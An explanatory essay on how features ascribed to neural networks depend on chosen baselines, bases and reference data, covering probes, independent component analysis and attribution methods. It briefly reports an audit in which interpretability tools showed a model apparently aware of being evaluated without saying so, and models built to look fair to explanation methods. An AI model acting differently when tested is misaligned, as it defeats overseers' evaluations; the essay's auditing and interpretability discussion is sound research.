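# How far the features found in neural networks depend on the chosen baseline and basis

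## What does it mean to say that a network has a feature, and how could that fail to be determinate?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Training sets the numbers used in these steps, so nobody knows in advance what a given part of the finished network does. Researchers try to find out by ascribing features to the network. A feature is a property that some part of the network's activity stands for, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or positive sentiment. Researchers vary the inputs and observe how a part of the network responds, or they alter the part and observe how the output changes. Either way, they choose a baseline to compare the activity with and a way to divide the activity into parts, and different choices can lead to different features.

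Most of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering, one of the field's two main approaches, as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Doubts about determinacy arise at the first step, because it is far from obvious that a network has parts of the right kind.

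### Layers, units, directions and circuits

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Each position in the new list is a unit, or neuron, and the whole list produced for one input is an activation vector. The activation vector is a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, such as two parts of unit 12 to one part of unit 40. The activity along a direction is a single number, as it is for a unit. Each unit is also a direction, the one along its own axis.

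In the simplest case, which researchers hoped would be the general one, a unit stands for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a hypothetical unit that is highly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Manipulating it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, so calling it a unit for blue would be uncontroversial. But many units are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is that networks encode more features than they have units, so features have to share units. Researchers therefore now look for features along directions in the activation space, and sometimes in curved or many-dimensional regions of it.

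A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out some behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two lines of work on circuits. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that still reproduces a capability on a set of test questions. Others trace how features combine to produce the network's decision on one input. In the tracing work, the parts of the circuit are features, so any arbitrariness in how researchers found the features also affects the circuit.

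Both kinds of work rely on attribution, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, define as scoring the parts of the input, training examples or network components that might have influenced a given output. An early method for images, occlusion, covers patches with grey squares and records how much the prediction changes. The grey is a baseline that someone had to choose. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

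### One word for two things

Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, treats the feature as the basic unit of a network's representations and adds that, ideally, one feature would correspond to one neuron. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the word means a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a layer's representation (a direction or the span of several) a feature, and require further evidence to establish whether the subspace means anything. Barez and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which a structure's activity must both predict a concept and causally affect the concept's expression.

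These definitions classify some cases differently. A randomly chosen direction counts as a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition but would almost certainly fail Barez and colleagues' test. An autoencoder unit that tracks a topic but has no effect on the model's output would almost certainly fail that test too. Two papers can therefore report different numbers of features in the same model without disagreeing about the model.

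An older confusion about the word "feature" underlies this question. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, documents it with quotations from two founding papers of the field. One of the papers treats features as things that weights connect, which puts them inside the network, but also says that neurons recognise "dog related features", which are on the dog, outside the network. The same things cannot be in both places, since no weight connects a snout to an ear. Philosophers of mind long ago distinguished the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. On a map, the ink lines are vehicles and the coastline is the content.

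*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same distinction to interpretability researchers, because it separates the question of which contents a model represents from the question of which of its parts carry them. It is clearest to use "feature" for the property and "unit" or "direction" for the vehicle. A researcher may find the right direction but misidentify what it represents, or she may be right that the model represents sentiment but look for it in the wrong place.

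Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a vehicle to have a content. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found no single concept of representation that they would all accept. The most permissive concept requires only that an internal state carry information about something. More demanding ones require that the information be useful for the system's goals, that it be in a format later stages can use, or that the system actually use it. To show what the permissive concept leaves open, they describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and an element of some visual texture. If carrying information is enough, the cell represents all three at once.

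### Baseline and basis

A baseline is the value against which someone measures a difference. The roof of a building may be 40 metres above the street and 290 metres above sea level, and the two measurements are consistent. For a unit in a network, the baseline may be zero, the unit's average activity, or its activity on some other chosen input. The grey squares used in the occlusion method are also a baseline.

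A basis is a set of directions used to split a position into parts. Suppose a café is 400 metres east and 300 metres north of a hotel, and a straight avenue connects them. The walk to the café has two parts if we measure it east and north, but only one if we measure it along and across the avenue, because it goes 500 metres along the avenue and no distance across it. The number of parts depends on the basis, even though the café stays in the same place. Joshi and colleagues similarly note that Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometric relations.

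A street plan is more useful to a pedestrian than a compass, because a pedestrian has to walk where the streets are. A network's own structure might similarly favour one basis over the others. Whether it does is a substantial question about the network, and the fact that one can describe an activation vector in many bases does not settle it.

### What does this unit detect?

A very small example is enough to raise the whole problem. Take a unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 or 1. Its output is

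g = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)

The unit adds its two inputs, subtracts one, and replaces any negative result with zero. It fires only when both inputs are 1. There are four possible pairs of inputs, so a person can work out its complete behaviour in under a minute.

People who know the same formula for this unit can describe what it detects in different ways. The natural description is that it detects both inputs being on at once. Someone who had only observed the unit while x2 was on would say that it detects x1, and all of their observations would support that. If someone describes the inputs by their sum and difference instead, the unit seems to detect a large sum.

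Even the natural answer depends on a convention. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe an electrical device with two input channels and three voltage ranges, low, middle and high. If one groups the middle and high voltages together, the output falls in that upper group exactly when at least one input does. The device then computes OR if the upper group means "true", and AND if it means "false". If one instead groups the low and middle voltages together, the output is high only when exactly one input is high, so the same unchanged hardware computes a third function, exclusive or. The little unit g is flexible in the same way. If 0 is read as "true" throughout, the unit for "both" becomes a unit for "at least one".

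Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, hold that for some physical systems there is no fact about which of several functions the system computes. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, replies that specifying what a gate does under every input voltage completes its computational description, even if the gate can be explained as computing either AND or OR. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, asks why the OR explanation would then succeed in one setting and the AND explanation in another, when the gate is the same in both. He thinks the difference must come from outside the gate, and he locates it in what the voltages represent.

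Egan has a strong case about what the table covers, which for g is four lines. But someone who asks what a unit detects usually wants to know how a 1 on that wire relates to the world, and the table doesn't include that.

### Relative, underdetermined, indeterminate

The answer already matters for auditing models. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research round-up, the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool that translates activations into readable descriptions. The tool revealed signs that the model was aware of being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. Suppose auditors conclude that a direction in some model represents "this is a test", and a colleague proposes another reading that fits equally well. What the auditors should do next depends on why there are two readings.

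The claim that a network has a feature may be relative to a choice that nobody has stated. For example, "this direction is unusually active" can be true compared with everyday conversation but false compared with exam questions. Two people who disagree about it may then both be right, and stating the baseline ends the dispute. This relativity is often harmless, but it becomes dangerous when a report omits the choice, because readers may assume a different one. An auditor who compares scores from two studies needs to know that both used the same baseline, or how to convert one score into the other.

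The claim may also be underdetermined, meaning that one reading is correct but the evidence so far does not show which. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them does not distinguish them, but testing them with a magnet does. The paper's examples from language models are less clear-cut. If a simple classifier predicts sentiment from a model's activations with 95% accuracy, that does not show it has found the single sentiment direction, because many directions may do about as well. A similar classifier can recover parts of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information it relied on, BERT's language modelling hardly got worse.

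The auditors in this case need more evidence. They could write tests that do not sound like tests, and stilted prompts that are not tests, and see whether the direction responds to tests or to stilted wording. They should also decide which claim they need to support. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature may predict a behaviour, serve to steer it, or mediate the model's own decision, and that each of these requires its own test. Using a feature in a monitor that only has to raise an alarm requires much less evidence than claiming that the feature explains why the model acted as it did.

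The third possibility is that the claim is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact for the evidence to reveal. The standard example comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and is detailed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. A translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language, who says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Pointing at more rabbits will not decide between them. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was ordinary underdetermination, which occurs in every science and gives no reason to doubt that there are facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different because the rival translations would remain even if we accepted a complete theory of nature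 that settled all the physical facts.

Quine's test is awkward for neural networks because researchers can come much closer to having all the facts about a network than a translator or neuroscientist can about a speaker. They can read off every weight and record every activation, and they can describe the behavior of g completely. If that description fits both "both inputs" and "at least one input", running the unit again won't decide between them. Something else would have to, perhaps the training history, what the inputs are connected to, or what later layers do with the output. Philosophical theories of content are proposals about which of these count. If none of these factors settles the matter, the content is indeterminate, and a safety decision that depends on which reading is correct has no fact to rest on.

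Such auditors could still rely on everything the rival readings have in common, including the result of any experiment in which someone suppressed the direction and watched the behaviour change. Quine himself thought that translators have good practical reasons to write "rabbit" in the dictionary, because it makes conversation go more smoothly.

Researchers can't always tell which of these situations they are in. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared assigning meanings to words with assigning numbers to things on a measurement scale, and *Measuring the Mental* weighs the case for and against this comparison as an illustration of indeterminacy. If the comparison holds, some of what looks like indeterminacy is closer to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and nobody has written one that converts "this is a test" to "this is stilted prose".

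Interpretability researchers face the same uncertainty about what a network's parts are. A sparse autoencoder may return a few coarse features or many fine ones, depending on settings that the experimenter picks. Someone who hopes, like Sharkey and colleagues, to carve the network "at its joints" will tend to see this as underdetermination and look for a better method. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. They think the right way to divide a network depends on the goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Biologists similarly study both organs and cells without asking which are the real parts of the animal.

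## What can covariation alone tell us about what a unit or direction stands for?

To work out what a unit stands for, researchers usually begin by recording its activity on a collection of texts or images and looking for a property of the inputs that rises and falls with that activity. Two quantities covary when they tend to change together over a set of cases. Measuring covariation takes little effort because it does not require changing the network. But the result depends on the set of cases, and when researchers study many units together, covariation often does not determine which axes to use.

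### Reading a feature off a record of activity

The simplest method is to read the inputs that activate the unit most. If the top ten sentences all concern weddings, the researcher labels the unit "weddings". Other methods correlate the unit's activity with a labelled property, or subtract its average activity on inputs without the property from its average on inputs with it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that these scores and many others depend only on two lists: the unit's activity on each input in a chosen dataset, and the degree to which each input has the property.

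Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three most activating pictures all show pets, but pets are also animals, so these pictures alone can't show which of the two labels is right. The other three rule out "animal", because they show animals that don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues then checked 18 scores for rating labels by making the labels too narrow or too broad and seeing whether the score fell. Only five passed both checks. Pearson correlation was among them, but the difference of means and the score based on top-activating inputs were not. No score can distinguish between labels that apply to exactly the same pictures. Without the cat, for example, every score would rate "dog" and "pet" equally.

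The same methods work for directions. The difference of means becomes the vector from the average activation vector of, say, negative reviews to that of positive reviews. A linear probe is a weighted sum of units, with weights chosen to separate labelled examples as well as possible. Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on.

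### The reference distribution

The covariance of a property x and an activity a is

Cov(x, a) = E[(x − E[x]) × (a − E[a])]

where E is an average over a reference distribution, meaning the possible inputs together with how often each occurs. The reference distribution enters three times. It sets the average of the property and the average activity, which serve as baselines, and it sets the weight of each case in the outer average. Dividing by the two standard deviations, which also depend on the reference distribution, gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

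Consider again the two-input unit g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). With inputs of 0 or 1, g is simply x1 times x2. If the inputs are independent, then

Cov(x1, g) = E[x1 × x1 × x2] − E[x1] × E[x1 × x2]

= P(x2=1) × (P(x1=1) − P(x1=1)²)

= P(x2=1) × Var(x1)

The second line uses the fact that x1 squared equals x1. How strongly the unit appears to track x1 therefore depends on how often x2 is on, even if the question is only about x1.

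| How the inputs occur | Correlation of g with x1 | Correlation of g with x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent; x1 on 50% of the time, x2 on 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Independent; x1 on 90% of the time, x2 on 50% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Independent; each on 50% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| x1 on 50% of the time, x2 always on | 1 | undefined |
| x1 and x2 always agree | 1 | 1 |

A researcher with the data in the top row would probably call g an x1 detector, and a colleague with the data in the next row would probably call it an x2 detector, even though the unit is the same and both did the arithmetic correctly. If all four pairs of inputs occur, a full record of inputs and outputs still shows what g does. The correlation reduces that record to one number, which depends on both the unit's behaviour and the frequencies of its inputs.

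When x2 is always on, it becomes a background condition, like those in the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information. The problem is worse when the two inputs always agree, because a unit for "both", a unit for "at least one", a unit for x1 regardless of x2 and a unit for x2 regardless of x1 would all produce the same record. More data of the same kind would not help. A single case with x1 on and x2 off would eliminate two of the four. That case is easy to supply for a unit with two inputs, but in a language model someone first has to suspect that two properties have been occurring together.

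Linear probes depend on the reference distribution in a less obvious way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare the difference of means, Δμ, with a probe direction proportional to

Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. A covariance matrix is a table of the covariances between every pair of units, much like the tables that neuroscientists compute from recordings of mouse neurons. If activations in both classes follow bell curves with the same Σ, no other direction separates the classes better.

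Suppose two units are each higher by 1 on average in positive reviews than in negative ones. Within each class they do not covary, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. The difference of means weights them equally, while the probe gives the second unit a quarter of the weight, so the two directions differ by about 31 degrees. If the extra variance arose because the reviews covered many subjects, using only restaurant reviews might remove it and align the two directions, even though the concept and the network stayed the same.

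### Evidence from language models

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the kind of sentence that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer depended on the text collection. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about what songs mean. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described dated historical events, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The sampled units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections.

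Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and sentences that lie close together resemble one another, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for units, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for what the examples share, and no evidence that units are better axes than random directions.

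Newer methods have a related problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder units using a common procedure in which one language model describes a unit and another scores the description. When they redrew the example texts from the same collection, the overlap between the ten highest-scoring units in each draw was close to chance, or lower, for three of the four scoring methods. Changing the text collection also reshuffled the rankings. They accept that some of this is legitimate, since a unit may respond only to computer code, but the rankings also disagreed between two collections of general web text. These results concern the reliability of the scores, and a unit's description may stay much the same even when its score changes a great deal.

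The examples collected for a unit sometimes leave out the decisive one. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that a public database's examples for one autoencoder unit did not include the programming keyword "endforeach". When an automated agent tried individual words in short templates, that keyword activated the unit most.

Truth is a harder case, and a more important one for building a lie detector. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements without the word "not". From layer 4 onwards, they separated true from false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got the answers almost exactly backwards, though this problem disappeared in the middle layers. One plausible explanation is that the early layers encode whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France"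 do, and that "not" has little effect on this. In statements without "not", the words belong together exactly when the statement is true, so the probes could not learn the difference from their training data.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) confirms that negation and a change of text collection cause failures in medical question answering, but finds that a change of register leaves the truth direction largely intact. In natural text, truth is also correlated with style, topic and how often a claim appears. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training models in an artificial world where each subject has one correct attribute and the experimenters control how many statements are false. This removes the confounds, but no deployed model will encounter that reference distribution.

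### Covariance leaves the axes open

In the cases so far, someone had already chosen the unit or direction to examine. A researcher who does not know which directions to examine may hope to find them from the data, and principal components are a natural thing to try.

They depend on the baseline. The usual procedure subtracts the average activation vector μ before looking for the direction of greatest variation. If someone subtracts another vector m instead, the analysis uses the matrix

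Σ + (μ − m)(μ − m)ᵀ

in place of the covariance matrix Σ. Suppose one unit has an average of 10 and a variance of 1, and another has an average of 0 and a variance of 4, with no covariance between them. After centring on the average, the first principal component lies along the second unit. Without centring, where m is zero, it lies along the first unit, because 1 + 10² is far more than 4. The centred component describes how the activation vectors differ from one another, whereas the uncentred one mostly describes how far they all are from zero. Subtracting the average of some other text collection gives yet another matrix, and possibly other components.

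Even with the average agreed, covariance may not single out any axes. Standard whitening shifts, rotates and rescales the data until every coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two coordinates covary. The covariance matrix is then the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Q is any rotation, the rotated data has the covariance matrix QIQᵀ, which is again I. Every direction has the same variance, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish one set of axes from another. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that someone who knows the mean and covariance of a linear mixture still has to find a rotation (or reflection). For BERT's activation vectors of 768 numbers, that rotation has 294,528 free angles.

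Whitening removes the differences in variance that would otherwise pick out the axes. Without whitening, the principal components are usually unique, but they change if someone rescales a unit. Covariance also gives no reason to think that features lie at right angles or along the directions of greatest variance.

A small example shows what covariance misses. Let s1 and s2 be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the four possible points are the corners of a square. Now rotate the square by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

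u = (s1 + s2)/√2 and v = (s1 − s2)/√2

and the corners lie on the axes, like those of a diamond. Both pairs of coordinates have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no covariance. If s1 distinguishes French from English text and s2 formal from casual, then u is high for formal French, low for casual English and zero for everything else. A researcher who had only the covariance matrix could not tell whether to call the features "language" and "formality" or to use these odd combinations.

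The fourth moment, the average of a coordinate's fourth power, does differ between the two cases. It is 1 for s1, which is always +1 or −1. The coordinate u is zero half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so its fourth power is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. For a coordinate at an angle θ to the original axes, the fourth moment is 1 + sin²(2θ), which is lowest exactly at those axes. The rotated coordinates also are not independent, even though their covariance is zero, because v is zero whenever u is nonzero.

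### When statistics can fix the directions

Independent component analysis builds on this difference. It assumes that the measurements are linear mixtures of independent sources, such as two pieces of music recorded by two microphones, and tries to recover the sources without knowing how they were mixed. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves a theorem that Pierre Comon published in 1994. If the mixing is invertible, no source is constant, and at most one source is Gaussian (distributed as a bell curve), the measurements determine the sources up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift. The sources are then identifiable in the useful sense, since the remaining ambiguity is only harmless relabelling.

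Sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a search for the least Gaussian directions tends to find the sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a more exact argument. If coordinates are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. For Gaussian sources of equal variance, the remaining second derivatives all equal the same constant, and the mixed ones stay at zero under every rotation. Two such sources form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. For non-Gaussian sources, the remaining second derivatives vary from point to point, and only swaps and sign changes keep the mixed ones at zero everywhere.

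Fourth moments are only one way to detect this. Forré gives a variable with three possible values whose fourth moment equals a Gaussian's. A search based on fourth moments would fail for such sources, though their directions are still identifiable in principle. His more general theorem shows that any two descriptions in terms of independent non-Gaussian sources must use the same directions, even when there are more sources than measured coordinates. This matters for networks whose features share units.

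Of the assumptions behind independent component analysis, independence is the hardest to meet, at least for language. Few of the properties that interest researchers are independent of one another. For example, French text mentions Lyon more often than English text does. The algorithm still returns directions when the assumption fails, but it is then unclear what they represent.

The guarantee also disappears if the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois, which Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised in 1999. For example, given people's heights and weights, one can replace each person's weight with its rank among people of the same height. Knowing someone's height gives no information about this rank, so the two are independent, and together they still determine the weight. But one could also start with weight and rank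 the heights, or start with some smooth combination of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent "sources" for the same data.

Non-Gaussian sources no longer help when the mixing can be nonlinear, because a nonlinear function can give a variable any distribution. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that one can stretch each source until it is Gaussian, rotate the results, and undo the stretching. This mixes the sources but leaves their distribution unchanged. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations make every new factor depend on every old one without changing the distribution of the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with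 six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the models with well-separated factors without the true labels.

Later work recovers identifiability by adding information or assumptions. In a time series, the sources must also be independent across time lags, which rules out many false solutions. Another approach uses an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or an experimental condition. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the sources become identifiable, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if their distributions change enough with that variable. Other researchers restrict the mixing, for example by requiring each source to affect only some of the measurements. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*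 (2021) proposes requiring the sources to influence the measurements independently of each other.

The statistics of a neural network layer's activations can thus identify the directions of its features if the features are independent and the layer combines them linearly. If the layer combines them nonlinearly, a researcher needs more than the activation vectors, perhaps a record of which texts came from which source.

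### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and use

Neuroscientists have dealt with this kind of evidence for much longer, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort it into four relations. Let r be a neural response, s the feature it may represent, and n the other features of the situation. H(s) is the entropy of s, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and I(s; r) is the mutual information of s and r, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A vertical bar means "given". Three of the relations then have formulas:

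- Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
- Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
- Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

A response is sensitive to a feature if an observer could infer the feature from the response, and specific to it if the feature explains most of the response's variation. It is invariant to other features if they explain nothing further once the feature of interest is known. Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish sensitivity from specificity. It can also miss a relationship. If a response is strong at both extremes of a feature and weak in between, the correlation may be zero even though the mutual information is high.

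Of these measures, invariance shows that the toy unit g is not just an x1 detector. When x1 is on half the time and x2 90% of the time, g's invariance to x2 is 0, because x2 explains everything about g that x1 does not. Sensitivity and specificity alone would suggest an x1 detector, since both are 0.76 for x1, against 0.20 and 0.09 for x2. The invariance is still 0 when the two frequencies are swapped, or at any other frequencies for which the inputs are independent and both vary. If x2 is always on, or always agrees with x1, the invariance is undefined (zero divided by zero), as it should be.

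Experimenters can measure invariance to x2 only if they have thought of x2. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a brain response that seems to represent the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and the others green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples would help tell the two apart. Experimenters often choose such unnatural sets of stimuli to separate features that normally occur together. The choice of stimuli also changes the measured values, as it did for g. For instance, nerve cells that respond to sound have higher estimated specificity when the sounds follow their natural distribution.

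The fourth relation is functionality, which means that later processes use the response as information about the feature. Covariation cannot establish this. Activity may spill over from a region that represents an apple's ripeness into a neighbouring region that plays no part in the decision to eat it. The neighbour's activity would then covary with both the ripeness and the decision. Intervention gives better evidence. When researchers electrically stimulated cells in a monkey's visual cortex that respond most strongly to motion in a certain direction, the monkey's reports of what it saw shifted towards that direction.

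Covariation can therefore support claims of sensitivity, specificity and invariance, but only relative to a set of inputs and a list of rival features. Researchers disagree about whether even all four relations together justify talk of representation. In their *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey think an earlier version of the framework overstates how much such talk explains and predicts.

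Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept in a language model is also the best one for steering the model. They constructed a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the plain difference of means. They used each direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, with the strength set so that all directions disturbed unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models tested, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. Steering worked better nearer the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. All the directions came from the same labelled activations, but finding out which moved the output most required an intervention.

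## How does the choice of baseline change which inputs get the credit?

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "goldfinch", and someone wants to know which pixels raised the score. An attribution method compares the network's output on a single case, such as this photograph, with its output on a baseline. It then divides the difference among the inputs, which are the individual numbers that make up the case. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two of the most widely used attribution methods. With either, changing the baseline can move all the credit from one input to another.

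### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. It fails as a measure of the input's importance when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

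Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a route instead:

1. Choose a baseline case x′, such as a black image.
2. Move in a straight line from x′ to the actual case x, changing all the inputs in step.
3. Measure the gradient for input i at every point on the line and take the average.
4. Multiply this average by the difference between the input's actual value and its baseline value.

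As a formula, the credit for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the way travelled. The credits of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in output. This property is called completeness, and it holds for every baseline, because adding up all the small changes along a route gives the whole change.

The baseline changes how the inputs to the unit g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) share the credit for its output of 1 at (1,1). From the baseline (0,0), the line to (1,1) runs through the points (α, α), where g is max(0, 2α − 1). Both gradients are 0 in the first half of the line and 1 in the second, so each averages 0.5 and each input gets a credit of 0.5. From the baseline (1,0), x1 never changes and gets no credit, while g rises steadily from 0 to 1 with x2, which gets the full credit of 1.

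| Baseline | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 in every row, and the credits always add up to 1. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three baselines.

In the middle row, x1 gets zero credit only because it is also on in the baseline. The unit still could not fire without it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction of danger, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

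### Shapley values and removed inputs

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Participants join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount they add by joining, averaged over all possible orders. To apply this to a model, researchers treat the inputs as participants and the output as the proceeds.

Most networks need a number for every input, so "removing" an input means giving it some other value. The simplest version uses the value from a baseline case. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this Baseline Shapley. For g at (1,1), it gives the same credits as the table above. With the baseline (0,0), for example, whichever input is switched on second gets all the credit. Each input is second in half of the orders, so the two share the credit equally.

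Other versions draw the replacement values from a distribution. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares four of these versions on a toy model that recommends an applicant for a removals job if the applicant is both male and a good lifter. For inputs of 0 and 1, this model is the same function as g. In the example, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The applicant in question is a man who lifts well.

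| Where the replacement values come from | Credit for "male" | Credit for "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match him on the inputs not removed | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Any applicant | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| A separate random applicant for each input | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats its two inputs identically, but in the first three rows "good lifter" gets most of the credit because fewer applicants have that property. Using matching applicants can even give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose another model recommends all men, regardless of lifting. Every good lifter among these applicants is male, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output, and the two inputs get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten inputs had no effect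 on the output but still received credit.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Crediting an input the model doesn't use can be informative if that input is a proxy for one it uses, as neighbourhood may be for race. Drawing replacement values independently of the other inputs avoids such credit, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur. Other researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave fairly on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

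Shapley's rule is often favoured because it is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. This theorem takes the proceeds of every possible group of participants as given. For a model, those proceeds depend on the replacement values, and the theorem doesn't determine which values to use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation. The credits also depend on what counts as an input. Kumar and colleagues show that if a table contains an exact copy of a column, counting the copy as a separate participant changes the credits, even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same.

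### Experiments on larger networks

Sturmfels and colleagues tried integrated gradients with several baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit. Any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. Using the image farthest from the original avoids this, but that image contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents an absence of information. A blurred copy gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Uniform random noise may match the image at some pixels by chance, and those pixels then get too little credit, so the researchers also averaged the results over many random baselines and over baselines taken from the training data.

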